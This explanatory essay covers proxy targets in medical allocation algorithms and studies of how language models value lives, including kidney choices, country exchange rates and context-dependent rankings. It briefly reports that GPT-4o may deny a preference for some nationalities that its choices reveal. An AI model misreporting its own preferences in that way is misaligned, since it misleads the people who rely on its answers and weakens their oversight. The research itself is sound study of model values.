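Narayanan and colleagues draw the general lesson that an algorithm can treat a group badly because of its target variable, the outcome it predicts, whatever its inputs are. Public information about the liver score listed its inputs, such as blood results and the donor's age. People who worry about discrimination also tend to ask about inputs, such as whether a system uses race or sex. The liver scheme's stated aim was to add as much life as possible, but its target was survival within five years, and the gap between the two is wider for patients with more years ahead of them.

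The best-known example is software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complicated illnesses, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the developers trained the software to predict each patient's cost, which is easy to get from billing records and usually rises with illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care, so the software underestimated their needs even though race wasn't one of its inputs. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic referral, the Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than the white ones. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of those patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. When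 they worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost with measures of health, the bias fell by 84%.

In both cases the developers predicted what they had data for. Narayanan and colleagues think this happens almost everywhere, because what people care about is nearly always harder to record than something close to it. For the liver score, they suggest collecting better data or requiring the ages of recipients to match some socially acceptable pattern. They like removing age from the inputs less, though it is easier to explain to the public. One commenter objected that a standard survival regression shouldn't count as AI. That may be right, but a more advanced model trained on the same five-year target would have the same problem, even if it predicted that target more accurately.

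The American case was simpler in that hospitals agreed they were looking for illness. Once researchers had shown that cost was a poor proxy, everyone knew roughly what to replace it with. People who want to change the liver score don't agree on a replacement. Someone who cares most about preventing deaths would predict survival on the waiting list, an advocate of life-years would predict survival over decades, and a believer in fair innings would also consider each patient's age. Better data would improve each prediction without showing which to use. As the patient groups point out, longer records now exist, so anyone who wants to keep the five-year limit has to defend it as a choice about which patients should live.

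## How language models value lives when asked

The developers of the UK liver score had to write down what it would predict, so critics could find the five-year limit and dispute it. A language model asked about the same patients has no written rule to check, so researchers have to infer its standards from its answers. They usually invent pairs of patients or events and count which ones the model picks. When they say a model "prefers" one patient, they mean it picks that patient more often.

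A doctor can question advice before acting on it, but a system that allocates organs makes the decision itself. In both cases, it is important to know whether the answers come from a view stable enough to check and, if wrong, correct.

### Two patients and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Earlier researchers had put the same choices to people. In the first 14 choices, the patients differed in age, how much they drank before diagnosis or how many dependants they had. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

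When patients differed in only one way, the models mostly favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, as most people did. They were less consistent about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants, while most people favoured those with more. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models agreed with most people on this, but their choices differed from people's once the patients also differed in age and drinking.

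A second test combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission) to make eight kinds of patient. All the models agreed with 289 people on the top two patients and the bottom two. For the four in between, people tended to give age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse. Some models chose by a single attribute. Both DeepSeek models always chose the 30-year-old, even one who had five drinks a day and a history of skin cancer, over a healthy 70-year-old who had one drink a month. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People made more trade-offs, and might choose the older patient if the younger one was both a heavy drinker and in poor health.

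The models also differed from people on cases that earlier researchers had designed to divide opinion. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours she would work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

The models' answers varied much less than people's. In the first 14 choices, people chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while eight of the models did so 0.2 to 6.2% of the time. When flipping a coin was also an option, people chose it fairly often and the models hardly ever did.

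Consistency is a merit in a system that allocates kidneys, since similar patients should get similar treatment. The problem there is the rule that no amount of drinking or illness can outweigh youth, which the public never voted for and few people would. Consistency is more of a problem in a system that advises, because a transplant committee asking about a contested case would get a firm recommendation with no sign that the public is split.

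### Responsibility without consequences

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 mostly newer models. They ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before answering, for a total of 19 configurations. In each pair of patients, one had a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet, and the other did not. The human answers came from earlier work by Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2024).

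On a five-point scale, the models rated the first patient's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. Both averages are near the top of the scale, so this question is easy to agree on. Agreement about the patient's responsibility for the disease and for going without a kidney is more informative. Models with extended reasoning also came close to people on both of these, while the other models gave lower scores.

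People were much more likely than models to give the kidney to the patient with no harmful history. Of the people, 67.6% chose that patient, 3.2% chose the other, and the rest left it to chance. Models with extended reasoning chose the patient with no harmful history only 9.4% of the time, and models without it did so 24.7% of the time. Nearly all the model configurations usually left the choice to chance. Models also rated a decision based on the patient's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

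Extended reasoning widened this gap. It raised responsibility scores in five of the seven comparable model families, but the models still allocated at random, perhaps slightly more often than before. The researchers also read the reasoning of models that had rated a patient highly responsible and then chosen at random. Most of this reasoning mentioned the patient's responsibility but gave priority to fairness or equal treatment. This looks like a consistent principle, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably show what produced its answer.

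The models' answers aren't necessarily wrong because they differ from the survey's results. Ethicists have no consensus that patients who harmed their own health should get lower priority, and Taurek would have tossed a coin to decide which group to save, even if one was larger. The people surveyed were also mostly Western and educated, and a majority view among them doesn't settle a moral question.

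The principle varies between models, however. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient with no harmful history, while GPT-5.4 mini chose the patient with one about 20% of the time. A hospital that used a language model to choose between similar patients could therefore be running a lottery or penalising smokers, depending on its supplier, without having debated either policy. When the model only advises, a doctor who reads in its output that a patient is responsible for his illness may wrongly assume that its recommendation takes this into account.

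What the patient had known also affected the models' choices much more than people's. Models without extended reasoning chose the less culpable patient 37.4% of the time when the other patient had known the risks, but 12.6% when that patient had no access to the information. Bad advice, whether from a person or an AI, excused the patient about as much as ignorance did. An adviser could reasonably raise the question of what a patient knew. But a system that allocated kidneys on that basis would need facts that medical records seldom contain, and patients would have a reason to claim they hadn't known the risks.

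### Why the models started leaving it to chance

All three researchers who wrote the responsibility study also worked on the earlier one, in which models hardly ever flipped the coin. To check whether wording explained the difference, they called the random option "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance", and the models still chose it. They think the difference comes from the patients instead. In the newer study, the two patients are otherwise identical and the scenario equalises the medical effects of the behaviour, so they differ only in blame.

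This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the earlier study still picked the lighter drinker when two patients differed only in how much they drank. But those descriptions gave only age, drinking and dependants, so the models could have used drinking to predict how well the kidney would do, rather than treating it as a fault.

A further test offers weak support for this. Hosseini and colleagues repeated their scenario with hip replacements, where smoking complicates recovery but doesn't cause the disease. The models chose the non-smoker 23% of the time, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer treatment. A few models produced most of the rise, and it wasn't statistically significant. Changes in how developers train newer models could also be part of the explanation. A cleaner test would give the same models the same two patients, with and without a sentence saying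 that drinking won't affect the transplant.

If the prediction account is right, one sentence about prognosis in a patient's file could determine whether drinking counts against him. So anyone who designs an allocation system should say whether past behaviour may count as evidence about the outcome, as a reason for blame, or not at all. Users can ask an AI adviser which of these it used.

### Exchange rates between lives

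An aid agency might have to make choices like the one between saving a life in Japan and saving a life in the United States. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the values behind such choices. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible events and asked which event each model would prefer. They also swapped the order of each pair to allow for any habit of picking the first.

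To turn the choices into numbers, they assumed that the value a model places on an event $x$ varies around an average $\mu(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The chance that it picks $x$ over $y$ then depends on how far apart the two averages are, compared with how much the values vary:

$$z = \frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution converts $z$ into a probability. If a model picks $x$ 84% of the time, $z$ is about 1. A computer then finds the averages and variances that best fit all the choices. Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, the estimated chance of such a circle was below 1%.

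To compare countries, the researchers varied the number of lives at stake in each and fitted a curve to the results:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $U_X(N)$ is the value of $N$ lives in country $X$. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same value as a given number in another. If the two curves have the same slope $a$, then $N$ lives in $X$ equal $M$ lives in $Y$ when

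$$\frac{N}{M} = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$$

With an invented slope of 1 and a gap of 2.3 between $b_Y$ and $b_X$, the ratio is about 10. Mazeika and colleagues report roughly this ratio for GPT-4o, which valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. It also valued American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. The researchers add that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

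People can object to this without survey evidence. Murray designed the DALY so that a death in Kigali would count the same as one in Paris, and most people would say that nationality shouldn't affect what a life is worth. Concern for poorer countries might explain why Pakistan ranks above the United States, but it can't explain why Japan does.

The ten-to-one figure is less certain than the direction of the bias. If the gap stayed at 2.3 but the curve's slope were 2, the ratio would fall to about 3. The ratio therefore depends on how much value the curve gives to additional lives as well as how strongly the model favours one country. On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much value as going from 1 to 10, which few health planners would accept. But the shape may only mean that the model picks 100 lives over 10 about as reliably as it picks 10 over 1, not that it considers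 the two increases equally important.

If an aid agency used GPT-4o's exchange rate in an objective function, the optimiser would save one person in Japan before nine in the United States. If the agency instead asked the model for advice, the same bias could go unnoticed, because each answer might look reasonable by itself. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores answers one at a time, would probably miss it. The agency would be more likely to find it by asking the same question many times with the countries swapped.

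### The same life in a different setting

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, doubted that a model has a single exchange rate. They gave five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, choices among 50 events and changed only the task in which the choice came up. The model might be writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or it might see only the question.

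The broad order of the events was similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical. But 60.8% of the events changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Rankings of deaths averted and years of life added in seven world regions were among the least stable. For the median comparison, the money value of a life was 1.89 times as high in one setting as in another. Across all pairs of events, the median exchange rate varied by a factor of 2.47. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven regions. It didn't do so for any region when writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when asked the bare question.

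As Ord argued about DALYs, a factor of two hardly matters when the options differ a hundredfold. But it can matter when they are closer. If a model's answers valued a life at $1 million in one setting and $1.89 million in another, a road barrier that cost $1.5 million per life saved would be worth building only at the higher value.

Rewording a question is a poor test of whether a model's answers will stay the same in a different setting. In a related task, where Llama 3.3 70B compared countries, changing the setting produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in only 10%. Hosseini and colleagues found that their result held when they changed the wording and the disease, but that doesn't show it would hold in a hospital's software.

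Trhlik and colleagues can't say whether a model's preferences change or whether it infers that different readers expect different answers. The distinction would matter little to a patient whose priority depended on the result. The researchers didn't test medical or legal settings, so a hospital would have to test the model in its intended role. Someone who wants advice can run a rough version of this test by asking the same question as part of a different task and seeing whether the answer changes.

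### More of a good thing

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved version of A to B. They used 100 ladders, each a series of seven statements that improved in one respect at every step. They compared each statement with 30 unrelated ones, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the ladder statement as that statement improved.

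On average, 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did best, at 80.1%. When the models saw two steps from the same ladder, they picked the higher one about 97% of the time, but they didn't apply that judgement consistently when the alternative was something else. The test is strict, because one fewer pick out of 20 is enough to fail. Most of the curves still rose overall.

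Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models are more coherent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had argued. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of its comparisons and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1%. Extended reasoning raised these figures to 58.6% and 74.3% but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The models were most coherent about life and species, where they passed 68% of comparisons without extended reasoning and 89% with it. For personal freedom, the figures were 38% and 39%. Trhlik and colleagues found judgements about human life unusually unstable, but they compared lives in different regions and changed the setting. Ajayi and colleagues kept the setting fixed and asked whether more of something good is better than less of it. The findings are compatible because a model can reliably treat saving more lives as better and still choose inconsistently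 about whose lives to save.

An allocator could therefore probably rely on such a model to choose a plan that saves more people of the same kind, but counting is enough for that. The allocator would need help weighing one group against another or safety against freedom, and the models are least dependable there. Someone who asks for advice about giving up some independence for her health could have the same problem, since a small improvement in one option might lead the model to reject it.

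Coherence isn't enough either. The DeepSeek models' rule of always choosing the younger patient was perfectly coherent.

### Advice about ordinary lives

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models respond to everyday dilemmas. The researchers collected 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit forums on careers, friendship, advice for men and advice for women. Each dilemma had two options. GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the labels into four broad values. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each chose one option per dilemma. All three tended to favour "Exploration & Growth" over "Benevolence & Connection". Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged.

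This tendency would suit one of the two people who were considering a promotion far from their ageing parents, but not the one who believes children have a duty to care for their parents. The models may still have chosen well, because some posters may have needed encouragement to leave. The test also made the models pick an option without explanation, whereas an assistant can first ask what matters to the user. But if many people put similar dilemmas to a few models that all lean the same way, people's choices may become more alike, as Chen and colleagues fear. In a system that allocated organs, the same leaning might favour a patient with ambitions over one who looks after other people, though Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

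### What to correct a model towards

Developers can change these judgements to some extent. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller open models, that is, trained them further on a limited set of examples. They used 132 people's choices between pairs of kidney patients, with 30 choices from each person for training and ten for testing. Before fine-tuning, the models predicted a person's choice correctly 54 to 58% of the time, little better than chance. Afterwards, they were correct 69 to 77% of the time. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, did about as well as a simple decision tree trained on the same choices. The models were given only descriptions of the patients, so none could match both people when two disagreed about the same pair.

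Fine-tuning also led the models to give undecided answers, but mostly on the wrong cases. More than 60% of these answers were on cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person hadn't. A committee couldn't treat such a model's undecided answers as a sign that a case was hard.

Mazeika and colleagues instead trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions it wasn't trained on. Developers can therefore shift a model's values, though the values they choose may be wrong. For instance, an assembly of Americans may not be the right group to decide how much American and Japanese lives should count.

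People's judgements may not be stable enough for AI to copy. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. They included two comparisons between patients on which participants in an earlier study had often changed their answers. Fourteen of the 20 chose the same patient in one comparison, and 12 did in the other. Four people changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their decisions.

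People who gave the same answer also had different reasons for it. Some counted past drinking against a patient because it might show how well she would look after the kidney, while others thought she should be held responsible for it. A model trained only on their choices would learn that drinking counts against a patient, but not which reason to apply to someone who has stopped.

A model that disagrees with a person's first answer may therefore agree with the answer she would give a week later. Its valuation of a life still shouldn't depend on whether it is writing a school essay. The experiments on numbers and words showed that similar influences affect people, but a committee can notice this, argue about it and commit to a written rule.

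When a language model helps allocate medical care, a published rule is a better target than a set of survey answers. Once a hospital has such a rule, ordinary software can apply it more predictably than a language model, but the model could explain the result to patients. When a model gives advice, it should usually aim for what the person herself thinks after reflection, so it needs to ask her and tell her where reasonable people disagree.

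Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI might be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously with considerable human oversight. A recommendation alone is of little use to an overseer, who needs to be able to change one fact about a patient at a time, such as age or drinking, and see whether the recommendation changes.
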